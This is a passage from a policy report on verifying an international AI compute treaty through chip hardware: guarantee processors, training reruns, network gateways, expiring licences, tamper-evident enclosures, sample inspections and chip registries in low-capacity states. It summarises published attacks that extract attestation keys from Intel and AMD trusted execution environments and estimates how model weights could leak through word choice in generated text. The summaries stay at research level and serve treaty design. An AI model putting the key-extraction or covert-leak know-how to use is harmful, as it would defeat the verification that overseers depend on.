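Petrie and colleagues proposed a more ambitious design in 2024, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG). It places a separate guarantee processor next to the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. All instructions and data entering or leaving the chip pass through this processor, so it can count operations, hash the training data and control which other chips the AI chip may exchange data with. By accounting for all of the chip's time, it could even help show what the chip did not do, such as take part in a certain kind of training. The rules are software, so members could change them without replacing the hardware.

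This design could replace more national work than any other. It would cover usage reports, much of the daily monitoring of a site and some enforcement. A state needs no expertise to read a signed report that a chip stayed within the rules, but specialists in chip security and machine learning have to translate the treaty into code and check that the code does what members agreed. A single team of specialists could serve every member.

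Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, say that the processor alone would not be enough. An international body would have to set the standard, oversee production, and register chip factories, data centres and any AI chips without the device. They also suggest that two rival blocs could share a design, with each supplying a guarantee processor built to the same specification. The device would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. Countries outside both blocs could rely on the device as long as they trusted the blocs not to collude. That would suit states that cannot audit a chip themselves, but the overhead would be perhaps 10 percent instead of 5.

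Nobody knows how much the device would slow the AI chip, because no one has published measurements with all traffic passing through the device. Related parts are further along in design than in practice. In 2025, Petrie proposed a component for the chip's memory that would monitor memory traffic, and Happel's TamperSec project is working on enclosures for AI hardware. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. A retrofit would matter a great deal to states with older hardware, but someone would have to visit each site to install it.

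### Rerunning part of the work

A verifier can also test a company's account of a training run by repeating part of the run. In proof-of-learning, a method that Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, the company saves snapshots of the model during training and records which data it used between them. The verifier picks a segment at random, trains from its starting snapshot on the recorded data, and checks whether the result matches the next snapshot. Shavit (2023) adapted this method to treaties. In that version, firmware on the chip would regularly hash the model's state, and inspectors would compare the hashes from a sample of chips with the company's records.

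Small rounding differences can keep a repeated run from matching the original exactly, so the verifier must allow some tolerance. A cheat can exploit this tolerance. Baker and colleagues point out that a company may be able to fake records for training it never did, and they recommend further tests of the code and data. Ansari calls the protocols nascent.

The verifier would also need a place to work, since no company will hand its model to foreign inspectors. The proposed solution is a jointly trusted data centre, where the verifier supplies and secures the computers. The inspected party controls the exits, limits outgoing communication to the agreed results, and may surround the room with metal shielding to block radio signals. The centre could be abroad and serve many countries.

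Rerunning the training computation would replace the engineer who reads training code to judge whether a report is plausible. But it requires more expertise than that engineer has, because machine-learning specialists must distinguish rounding differences from fraud. It also requires hardware similar to the original. A low-capacity state could host the chips and store the records, but the analysis would have to happen elsewhere.

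### Monitors outside the chip

Baker and colleagues see serious security problems in relying on AI chips to report on themselves. They also propose separate monitoring devices, some of which could be fitted to existing data centres. Their analysis concerns thousands of chips running for months, so it may not fully apply to a cluster of 64 chips.

One type of device records network traffic. Harack and colleagues (2025) suggest a "digital perimeter" around a cluster, and Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) develop a version in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Their gateway would sit on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. It would hash the contents of all messages and send only the hashes to the verifier. It would also rewrite message headers and release messages on a fixed schedule, so that an operator could not hide signals in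 the headers or timing. Splitters in the optical fibre would let each side watch what the device sends, so neither would have to trust the other's processor.

The operator would keep the original data. Later, the verifier would choose some hashes and ask for the matching data, which a secure facility would compare with the declared work. The verifier doesn't have to check everything. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

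P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding a false one. If one in twenty is false, 60 checks give a 95 percent chance. The same arithmetic applies to rerunning random segments of a training run. The number of checks needed depends on the share of false records, not the size of the data centre, so checking a small cluster takes almost as much work as checking a large one.

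The gateway's weak point is text generated by an AI model, because an operator can hide information in the choice of words. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of one) could leak even after verification. With 200,000 GPUs at full output, the leak would total 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rate per chip, a 64-GPU cluster would need about 20 years, so the leak is a much smaller problem for the data centres a low-capacity state is likely to have.

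Nobody has yet built the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. The scheme works only if no other connection leaves the building, and ensuring that requires physical monitoring. The gateway would reduce the need for experts on site, but not for guards, cameras or inspectors.

Limiting bandwidth may be more practical for countries that mainly use other people's models. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, say, 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links can carry the text of a chatbot's answers, but not the data that groups of chips must exchange to train a large model together. An inspector could confirm the wiring without seeing any code. However, the measure is becoming less effective as developers learn to train with less communication.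 Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

Electricity meters are simpler still, and most data centres have them. They can show that a site is using far more power than its declared work should need. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings wrongly suggest AI training, so a meter reading is only a reason to ask questions, and someone who knows the site's equipment would have to ask them.

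### Licences that run out

An offline licence is a signed permission that expires. Without one, a chip slows down or stops. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes a licence with both a budget and an expiry date, which the chip enforces without contacting a network. The budget must be something the hardware can measure, such as operations, tokens or running time.

In Petrie's design, a circuit on the chip generates a random number, and the owner sends it to the licensing authority. The authority signs a licence that includes the number and an allowance. The circuit checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer built into the chip, then adds the allowance to its balance. Each licence needs a new random number, so the owner cannot reuse an old licence. The balance falls as the chip works, and when it reaches zero, the circuit blocks the logic it controls.

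To make the lock hard to bypass, Petrie would spread thousands of these circuits, or security blocks, across the chip. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and an H100 has 80 billion:

10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the chip

Ansari doubts that 40,000 is enough once designers add protection against physical attacks. But even twice as many would take up only 1 percent of the chip, so space does not seem to be the obstacle.

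Kulp and colleagues (2024) suggest a milder penalty that cuts a chip to 1 percent of its performance when its licence expires. They compare this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features for a fee. A group of 64 H100s with valid licences reaches 10²² operations in about 43 hours, but would take six months without them.

Licences could ease a low-capacity state's hardest task, finding hidden chips. If every chip needed its licence renewed to keep working, an undeclared cluster would soon become nearly useless wherever it was. The government would need a small office to handle applications, and hardly any technical knowledge. Legacy chips would keep running without a licence, though, so the state would still have to search for those for years.

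Weak internet connections matter less for licence renewals than for location checks. An owner could bring the renewal file on a memory stick, and a 90-day licence would outlast most cable failures. A more likely problem is that an understaffed ministry forwards applications late and a hospital's or university's chips stop working.

An operation budget also doesn't distinguish training from answering customers' questions, since both use operations. A budget of 10²² would rule out a large training run, but it would also shut down a busy chatbot on those 64 chips after two days. A licence that treats the two differently needs a reliable way to tell them apart. Ansari cites classifiers that recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested them on operators who disguise their work.

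Licence renewal could depend on one authority or several. Petrie and colleagues propose requiring signatures from all, or a majority, of a defined group of governments. If all five governments in a group must sign, one that fails to reply can stop every chip as the licences expire. If three of the five are enough, renewal can continue with two absent. Baker and colleagues describe a version in which a few of the inspected state's own chips issue the licences and the verifier only observes. The verifier learns which chips are in use but cannot switch them off, which may make the scheme easier to accept.

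### How soon the designs could be ready

Ansari rates each of the 20 mechanisms as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". The mechanisms that a treaty would need most are mainly rated "requires R&D", which means that they are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

| Design | National task it could take over | Expertise needed to interpret the output | Ansari's rating |
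|---|---|---|---|
| Existing counters | Routine usage reports from cooperative owners | Basic training; an engineer for odd readings | Requires R&D (all on-chip metering) |
| Trusted execution environment | Checking declared software and test results | Security specialists to approve the program; none for a yes or no | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Usage reports, much site monitoring, some enforcement | Chip and software specialists to vet the rules | Requires R&D |
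| Partial rerunning | Reviewing the code and records of training runs | Machine-learning specialists with similar hardware | Requires R&D |
| Network gateway | Watching for undeclared work at a known site | Network and machine-learning specialists | Not rated |
| Power metering | Spotting large unexplained use | Someone who knows the site's equipment | Deployable for coarse detection |
| Offline licence | Searching for hidden new chips; stopping forbidden use | Clerical staff for renewals | Requires R&D; speculative if several states must sign |

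The "requires R&D" rating for trusted execution environments was based partly on their limit to single GPUs, which no longer applies. The rating still seems fair for treaty use, because the 2026 tests measured speed, and Asad and Grunseid say they did not examine whether the protection would withstand an attack.

For on-chip metering, Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues (2024) that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the technology. It would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If companies started now, the system would be in place between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. An agreement signed before then would have to rely on inspectors, meters and company records for most of its evidence about how chips are used.

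### Operation counts and danger

Baker and colleagues stress that proving a model took fewer than X operations is different from showing that X is the right limit. Even a perfect count would measure only the computation used, and developers get more capable models from the same amount of computation every year.

They can also build on work done elsewhere. Ansari notes that fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to new purposes, typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation used to train the model. Someone could download a model that took 8 × 10²³ operations to train and fine-tune it on 64 H100s in less than a day and a half, without reaching the approval threshold. A model can also be more capable than the operation count suggests if it learns from the outputs of a larger model, which is called distillation, or if it computes for longer before it answers.

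In a country with few chips, these methods, which need less computation, are the more likely route to a dangerous model, and a limit on total operations does little to stop them. A verifier would have to test the models, and in 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that the science of such tests was at an early stage. A ministry without AI engineers could file a signed statement that a run stayed below 10²² operations, but to argue for a lower limit it would need people who know what such a run can produce.

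## How far a chip's report can be trusted when its owner may cheat

Timed replies, usage records and licences all depend on secrets inside the chip. Every attestation is only as credible as the chip's root of trust, the part that holds its keys and the code it loads first. Anyone who extracts the signing key can forge any report, and it will pass the verifier's check. A cheap computer at the declared site could then send records showing only permitted use while the AI chip trains a forbidden model somewhere else.

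Data-centre operators routinely protect their own machines from theft and intrusion, but under a treaty the owner is the suspect. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a plan for facilities that could keep AI models safe from the most capable foreign states, with strict partitions and links that carry data in only one direction. RAND thinks operators could build them today with proven technology. However, the plan depends on the owner helping to defend the facility, including by choosing the guards and watching the doors. An owner who wants to cheat on a treaty has the chip for years in a private building, and can buy more chips of the same type to practise on.

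### Keys taken from trusted machines

The closest thing on sale today to a chip built to verify a treaty is a processor with a trusted execution environment, and researchers have repeatedly broken these environments. Most published attacks target the server's CPU, but they matter for AI chips too. Asad and Grunseid explain that a verifier checks a protected Blackwell system through two linked reports, one from Nvidia's GPU and one from the Intel CPU that hosts it.

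BadRAM, an attack on AMD's server processors, was an early warning that attestation reports can be faked. The researchers who discovered it needed less than $10 of equipment to do so, according to ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*. The flaw was still rated only medium in severity, on the grounds that attackers faced a high barrier to entry.

In 2025, two research teams published WireTap and Battering RAM, physical attacks that could expose attestation keys on third-generation Intel Xeon servers. Intel (2025) replied that its memory encryption does not cover such attacks and that it would not issue a formal vulnerability notice. It advised anyone relying on an attestation to check how well the machine is physically protected.

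Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extended the attacks to newer servers. They extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines that were officially rated as trusted, using less than $1,000 of equipment, where earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. They then passed Nvidia's attestation check while running GPU work without protection, using a report from a different computer. They also extracted signing keys from protected software on AMD's Zen 5 processors.

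Neither Intel nor AMD offered a fix for the flaw behind the TEE.fail attack. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps the company's position that physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out mitigations for the same reason. AMD does make exceptions. In December 2025 it released fixes for another attack that needs physical access, although its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes that attack as out of scope too. But a software update would not be enough for the flaw behind TEE.fail, and *TEE Anchor* (2026), published almost a year later, still concludes that a fix requires new hardware.

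The makers' replies are reasonable for the product they sell, because their customers rent machines in large clouds and rely on the cloud company to keep strangers away from the servers. But Chuang and colleagues point out that some cryptocurrency services use the same processors so that users don't have to trust whoever operates the machine. A treaty would use them for the same reason, so these services are probably its nearest precedent, and the researchers broke the security of several.

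*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), the newest result, describes a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. Anyone who already runs such a server would need to spend almost nothing on equipment. Milan is an older generation, but a university with a small budget is likely to have older servers.

These results don't carry over directly to Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, whose ordinary processors are Nvidia's own. Every link in the rack is encrypted, but that alone is weak evidence that the rack would withstand an attack by its owner, because the broken Intel and AMD processors encrypt their memory too. VentureBeat nonetheless presents the rack's encryption as a way for customers to verify security for themselves. Research on attesting AI models often doesn't address attacks by the owner. *PAL*M* (2026), which develops attestations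 of a model's properties on H100s, assumes that nobody physically attacks the hardware or swaps one GPU for another.

### What a stolen key is worth

With one extracted Intel key, Chuang and colleagues could sign false reports on any machine. A chip registry would limit the damage if it tied each key to one serial number and one site. A cheat would then have to extract a separate key for each chip or server whose reports they wanted to fake. The equipment is reusable, though, so each key after the first would mainly take labour.

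The physical fingerprints that Tee and Happel propose would make a stolen key less useful for faking a location. In small-scale tests, the method re-identified GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy. But a fingerprint does not reveal whether the owner has falsified the usage counter of a real chip at its declared site.

Several of the cryptocurrency services responded to TEE.fail by checking that a machine is in a secure cloud facility, or by accepting only listed processors known to be in safe places. This helps because, as *TEE Anchor* notes, the 2025 attacks require someone to install a device in the machine, which is harder in a tightly guarded data centre. For a treaty, this only partly solves the problem, because the evidence that a chip is in a guarded building may come from the chip itself, and the guards work for the party suspected of cheating. Someone independent therefore has to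 confirm that the building is secure.

### Tamper-proof and tamper-evident

Interference with a tamper-proof chip would fail. A tamper-evident chip is built so that interference leaves traces an inspector can find.

Nobody can currently promise tamper-proof hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first part of the FlexHEG proposal, specifies a tamper-proof enclosure but says early versions may have to compromise on security. The second part, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), says states can probably defeat even the best available enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against well-resourced attackers as an open problem.

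Ansari argues that a treaty does not need tamper-proof chips, and bases the argument on who the attacker is.

| Adversary | Realistic attacks | What the hardware has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Company avoiding costs or reports | Mostly software: weak firmware, disguised workloads, flaws in licence checks | Make cheating cost more than compliance |
| Well-resourced group in a permissive country | Selected physical attacks with tools available commercially | Make cheating cost more than compliance |
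| State with semiconductor laboratories | Altering chips one at a time; planting a backdoor in a whole production run | Leave evidence that others can detect |

A state laboratory could open and alter almost any single chip. Ansari contends that doing this to thousands of chips would be economically implausible even for a state, so a treaty can accept that some chips will be vulnerable as long as alterations can be detected. This approach follows the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which looks for signs that a state has interfered with declared nuclear material rather than trying to make interference impossible.

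This argument is persuasive for attacks that require a laboratory and hours of effort per chip, but less so for the attacks of the past two years. TEE.fail brought a physical attack within reach of hobbyists, so the difference between what a company and a well-resourced group can do matters less. The attack on Milan processors weakens the argument further, because a software attack breaks no seal and may leave nothing for an inspector to find. The chip itself has to resist that kind of attack, and the owner has to install updates promptly.

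Aarne and Petrie doubt that commercial designs will resist attack well enough, because chip companies hurry to release products before their competitors and few buyers can judge a chip's security. They prefer open-source security processors that outside experts can examine, and cite OpenTitan and Caliptra as promising starts. The enclosure is harder to examine, because nobody can prove that a physical barrier is correct, which is sometimes possible for a program.

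Seals also don't help if the chip was compromised before it was sealed. Ansari considers a backdoor planted at the factory the more serious threat from states, because it would spread across a whole production run. Aarne and Petrie propose international oversight of production to prevent this. For blocs that distrust each other, they also suggest nesting several enclosures, each made by a different bloc. Alternatively, each bloc could make the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give both a motive to make them strong. A low-capacity state could do none of this itself, but it would benefit as any other buyer would.

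### Enclosures and seals

Banks and governments have used sealed security processors for decades. *Technical Options* counts four devices, from IBM and Private Machines, that hold the highest rating for physical security under the US standard FIPS 140. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, though someone broke an older IBM model. AI chips are harder to enclose because air or liquid has to carry their heat out through the barrier, and Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts.

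A passive enclosure only shows the damage from a breach. Another kind derives the chip's secret key from physical properties of the enclosure wall, such as the electrical behaviour of an embedded mesh, so cutting the wall destroys the key. An active enclosure uses sensors to detect a breach, then erases the keys or permanently disables the chip. At Security BSides Las Vegas (2025), a hacker conference, researchers presented a mechanism that destroys a valuable chip, such as an AI accelerator, when a sensor detects tampering. They described it as immediately deployable. Manufacturers could fit it and a sensor when they package the chip, which would also protect the chip in transit.

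An active enclosure may suit a low-capacity state badly. Its sensors need a battery to keep working through power cuts, and some of them detect abnormal voltage or temperature. In a building with unreliable electricity and failing air conditioning, the designers would have to make very sure that the enclosure did not register a power fault or overheating as an attack. One false alarm would destroy an H100 worth about $31,000, at the 2025 price used in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. A passive seal can also give a false alarm, but that would only require an inspection.

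Repairs are another difficulty, because ideally nobody would open an enclosure after sealing it. *Technical Options* cites Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Confirmed hardware faults caused 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions. At that rate, 64 chips would have at most about ten hardware interruptions a year, and not every fault would require opening the enclosure. Spare chips inside it could cover some failures. For the rest, a country with no authorised repairer would have to send the sealed equipment abroad or wait for a repairer to visit.

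Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit around each chip. An enclosure could hold a whole rack or be the data centre itself. There would be fewer seals to check, but a single breach would expose more chips. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes securing the whole building by combining attestation with tamper-evident cameras that third parties can access, and with verifiable control over who enters.

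Cameras and seals like those used for nuclear materials would be fairly simple to adapt, according to *Technical Options*, and most data centres already have cameras. Attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but doing so unnoticed on a large share of a data centre's chips would be much harder, especially if several kinds of protection are layered. Cameras and seals look like the most practical option for the next few years, at least where someone can visit the site.

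### Inspecting a sample

A broken seal does nothing until somebody looks at it. Tamper evidence therefore brings back the inspectors that attestation was supposed to replace, whether they come from a treaty body or from other members. They can examine a random sample, and the formula for checking a company's records applies again, with f as the share of altered chips and n as the number examined:

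P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose the owner has altered 1 percent of a large fleet and the inspectors examine 300 chips. The chance that all 300 are unaltered is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the inspectors have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip. That chance is nearly the same whether the fleet has 10,000 chips or 100,000. At ten minutes per chip, the work would take 50 hours, or a little over three working days for two people.

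That calculation assumes the inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If they recognise only a share s of them, f in the formula becomes s × f. With s at one half, the chance of detection falls to 78 percent, and the inspectors would need about 600 chips to bring it back to 95 percent. If the owner used a software attack that leaves no trace, s is zero and no sample is large enough. Nobody has published a realistic value of s for AI chips, so the 95 percent is an upper limit. Avellar and Grunewald describe the alleged use of replica servers with copied labels, which suggests that s would be low if inspectors only glanced at the labels.

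The owner can also keep altered chips out of the sample. *Technical Options* warns that a cheating owner might report a few as lost or unavailable. Inspectors should draw the sample from the chip registry, not from the machines they are shown, and count every missing chip as a failure until someone accounts for it. However, an honest government with poor records would fail such a test fairly often.

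For small clusters, the formula slightly understates the inspectors' chances, because they never examine the same chip twice. Suppose a cluster has 64 chips in eight servers. If the owner has altered all eight chips in one server, a random sample of 20 chips has a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them. If the owner has altered only one chip, the chance falls to 31 percent. The inspectors would need to examine 61 chips to raise it to 95 percent, so they might as well check all 64.

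One altered chip is of little use to a cheat, however, because at 10¹⁵ operations a second it would need over 30 years to reach the draft agreement's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. Half of the 64 chips could finish a forbidden run in about a year, but a sample of only five chips would expose the cheating 97 percent of the time. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, a cheat who altered just 1 percent would have 100 chips, enough to finish the run in under four months. A small cluster is therefore easier to inspect than a large one, because a cheat has to alter a larger share of its chips to finish a forbidden run in a practical time.

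Inspectors also have to visit often enough, because a seal reveals tampering only when someone checks it. Since 64 altered chips working together could complete a forbidden training run in six months, an annual inspection might find the evidence only after the model existed. *Technical Options* proposes that enclosures send a regular signal that they are intact, with an investigation when the signal stops. In a country with frequent outages, the signal would often stop without explanation, as would responses to the location checks.

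### Choosing the weakest supervisor

Weaker protection might be enough for a low-capacity state, because its government probably has no semiconductor laboratory and the most likely cheat is a smuggler or a local company. *Technical Options* considers software backed by trusted execution environments probably insecure against sophisticated actors with unrestricted physical access, but possibly sufficient for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break it. A company that cheated would also have to worry about whistleblowers, so it would want to involve only a few trusted employees. But dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in rigging its cars to pass emissions tests, so that worry does not always prevent larger schemes.

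The case for trusting a chip's report was stronger when physical attacks seemed expensive. The equipment for one such attack, TEE.fail, costs about 3 percent of the price of one H100, so a smuggler with a container of AI servers can afford it. Today's trusted execution environments therefore need some outside check on who can physically access the machines, even against local cheats with modest resources.

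The chips in a country may belong to foreigners. A strong state or a large foreign firm could build a data centre where supervision is weakest and bring its own engineers and guards. It could develop the attack at home, on identical chips, and send a few people to carry it out. The host's officials might be honest and still notice nothing. O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence that AI chips are already being diverted on a large scale to countries under US export controls. Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheat is a well-resourced state, and a treaty would not confine that state's chips to its own territory.

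*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* offers a way to think about deterrence. It borrows the idea of a covert adversary from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell: someone who will cheat, but only if the cheating is likely to stay hidden. Such an adversary holds back when

P × L > G

where P is the chance of detection, L is the loss if caught and G is the gain from cheating. If P is 95 percent, a loss slightly larger than the gain is enough. If P is 10 percent, the loss has to be more than ten times the gain. A host with few inspectors lowers P, and a host with weak courts, or one that depends on the foreign investor, lowers L as well. The very features that make a state low-capacity would therefore attract a covert adversary, unless other members supply the inspections and can penalise the owner at home.

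Weaker security is therefore safe only for small clusters whose owners are known. Ordinary seals and a few short inspections a year could be enough for a university with 64 chips. A foreign-owned site with 10,000 chips needs permanent cameras, surprise inspections and checks on a sample of hundreds of chips, even if the host government could do little with the chips. The hardware should meet the same standard at both sites because owners resell and move chips. The treaty body could vary the inspections, but it must know who really controls each site, and the host may have only a company register with little detail.

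## The work that hardware leaves to the state

This section assumes the best case for the hardware, in which seals and inspections make the chips' reports trustworthy enough and usage attestation is in service. By the estimate Ansari cites, attestation would be in service in 2032 at the earliest. A state that wants to join would still have to do everything the reports cannot do for it. Depending on the duty, chips might remove the work, reduce it, shift it to someone else or leave it unchanged.

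### Duty by duty

Hardware helps least with finding the chips already in a country, because only chips that someone has already found will answer a landmark server. It helps more with new chips, because the manufacturer can record each serial number before export and the verifier can expect a first reply within, say, 30 days of delivery. Customs officers would then have less need to recognise an AI server on sight, but they would still have to stop shipments that arrive without the right papers.

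The 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues also requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves a chip. No measurement can show what an owner intends, so the owner must still file the notice, and the state must follow up with owners who forget. After the move, a timing check can confirm that the chips reached the right city, which may save the state a visit.

Hardware can also do only part of the reporting on use. A chip can sign a total of the operations it has done, but the draft asks for a report, with the code and the data, before a large training run begins. The company would write that report, and the verifier would later compare it with the signed totals. Officials of the host state would have little to read, but they would still need a law that lets them demand the report.

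Challenge inspections might become rarer, but even for one visit in ten years, a state would have to give inspectors the right of entry and issue their visas quickly, so it would need almost as much capacity as before.

When another member raises a concern, the state has five days to explain and could send signed records in its reply. Faulty readings will also lead members to raise some concerns they otherwise would not have. An expired licence can slow a chip down as a penalty, but it cannot establish who broke the rules, impose a fine or hear an appeal.

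| Duty | Effect of the hardware | What the state still does |
|---|---|---|
| Find existing chips | Untouched | Searches, tip-offs, rewards for owners who come forward |
| Follow new chips into the country | Shrinks | Customs checks; tracing chips that never start replying |
| Keep the chip registry | Shrinks, and could move to a treaty body | Makes owners declare chips, sales and scrapping |
| Check that registered chips stay in place | Moves to the verifier | Resolves alerts that the verifier cannot |
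| Give notice of transfers | Untouched; checking arrival shrinks | Collects notices and pursues late ones |
| Report training runs | Moves to the operator and verifier | Keeps the legal power to demand code and data |
| Monitor declared sites | Shrinks | Secures access for cameras, seals and guards |
| Admit inspectors | Untouched, though visits may be fewer | Visas, right of entry, escorts |
| Answer other members' concerns | Shrinks if the readings are reliable | Contact office; local enquiries |
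| Stop and punish breaches | Mostly untouched; licences could stop some chips | Police, prosecutors, courts, emergency powers |
| Oversee researchers and protect whistleblowers | Untouched | All of it |

Verification built into chips would not eliminate any of a state's duties, but it would reduce or move some of the technical, repetitive work. The work left to the state would be mostly legal. The chips would therefore help a good deal in a state that has working courts but few engineers, and only a little in one whose courts barely function.

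### Who keeps the registry

Chips that report their own location still need a registry, because the verifier has to compare the measured location with a declared one. Suppose the landmarks place a chip within 60 km of Nairobi. If the chip's registry entry gives a data centre in Nairobi, nothing is wrong. If the entry gives Mombasa, about 440 km away, someone has moved the chip without updating the record. If there is no entry, the verifier has found either an undeclared chip or a clerical error.

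A chip's location is "only meaningful in context", as Tech Policy Press wrote in objecting to tracking. This is a better argument for keeping good records than for rejecting tracking. IAPS drew that conclusion in 2024, when it recommended combining timing checks with a centralised chip registry.

The registry matters even more when a chip does not reply, since a verifier notices a missing reply only if it was expecting one. The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows that records can reveal a discrepancy without any location technology. According to Bloomberg's reporting, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) summarises, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's own count of its servers came to the equivalent of about 86,000. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China, and some may have an innocent explanation. But investigators know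 about the gap because they can compare Nvidia's count with a record of imports.

Chips could supply part of the registry automatically. A new chip might send its serial number when it first starts up, and the verifier could record the measured location as the chip's registered location. That would reduce data entry, but it would also register a smuggled chip as legitimate at the smuggler's address. To prevent this, somebody has to declare the destination before the chip arrives. A person or a company also has to supply the owner's identity, because timing measurements don't reveal it.

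Someone has to keep the registry. The manufacturer knows the serial number and the first buyer, but soon loses track of the chip. Feldgoise explained to Tavenner that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. The owner knows where the chip is but may have a reason to lie. A treaty body could run the registry for all members, so that a small state would not have to provide the software, the backups or most of the staff.

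The treaty body could not make a reluctant company in another country fill in the form. The state would still have to enforce the duty to declare, but it would not have to run a registry, which would be a real reduction in its work. Much of the data would also come from a few companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, and such companies presumably keep good inventories. The difficulty is with small owners, who make up a larger share of the market in some countries than in others.

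### Chips that nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten split the enforcement of an AI agreement into three sub-problems. The first is preventing escape, or making sure that chips already under monitoring aren't used to break the rules. The second is preventing uncontrolled acquisition, which requires following every new chip from the factory into a monitored building. The third is detecting hidden capacity, or finding existing chips that nobody declared.

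Verification built into chips mainly addresses escape and acquisition. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that both remain manageable even if the agreement has to cover ever smaller clusters, because each chip carries its own monitoring and only a few companies can make new chips. Hidden capacity, however, becomes intractable. Yet the eight proposals they compare give hidden capacity less attention than escape.

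If no new chip can reach an unmonitored building, a low-capacity state needs to search for hidden chips only once, when it joins. Foreign specialists could help with a single search more easily than they could staff a permanent office. But keeping new chips out of unmonitored buildings is hard, since a single unguarded trade route would mean searching again.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a project by Epoch AI, a research group, that used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate data centres housing 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about three million. The project looked only for large sites, so a broader search might locate more. Ownership is easier to establish, and Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the chips to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving on the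 order of a million unaccounted for.

A government cannot work out which chips are on its territory from knowing who owns them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves location out of its estimates because a company with headquarters in one country may build its data centres in another. Customs data suggest that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, which leaves about 18 percent for all other countries. That is noticeably more than the tenth implied by the estimates Gomes reports. These national totals still do not show where in a country the chips are.

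Satellites can supply addresses for the largest sites. They reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, and may fail below that size. The evidence comes from one image classifier, built by Joshua Clymer, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed the few smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten explain the drop by the cooling equipment:

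- At 10,000 H100s, a site needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres.
- At 1,000, it can use air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket.
- At 100, the whole installation fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

The number of sites to check also rises as the minimum size falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, the power draw of a cluster of 100 H100s. A cluster at the 2025 draft's threshold of 16 H100s would draw about 16 kilowatts, too little to stand out even on an electricity bill. If operators deliberately conceal their sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden ones with even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

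### Old chips and smuggled chips

Legacy chips will make up a shrinking share of AI computing capacity once new chips have the features an agreement needs. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that pace continued and every chip sold from now on had those features, existing chips would provide 38 percent of capacity after one year, 15 percent after two and less than 6 percent after three. The decline would start later than this, because most chips on sale today lack many of the features.

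Even a small share can do harm, because a thousand H100s would reach the draft's ceiling in about 12 days. The global average would also be too optimistic for poorer countries that buy second-hand chips, and they would have to rely on guarded buildings and external monitors for longer. Koopmanschap and Barten say it is still unclear whether external monitors can cover every kind of older chip.

Smuggling also leaves chips registered in the wrong place. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, in roughly 466,000 physical chips. The 90 percent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Publicly known allegations account for almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. To estimate the total, Epoch AI used a central assumption that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and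 corporate fraud. A second calculation, based on the number of dealers in China and how much each sells, gave a similar result. The estimate is sensible, but it depends heavily on a guess about how much smuggling stays hidden.

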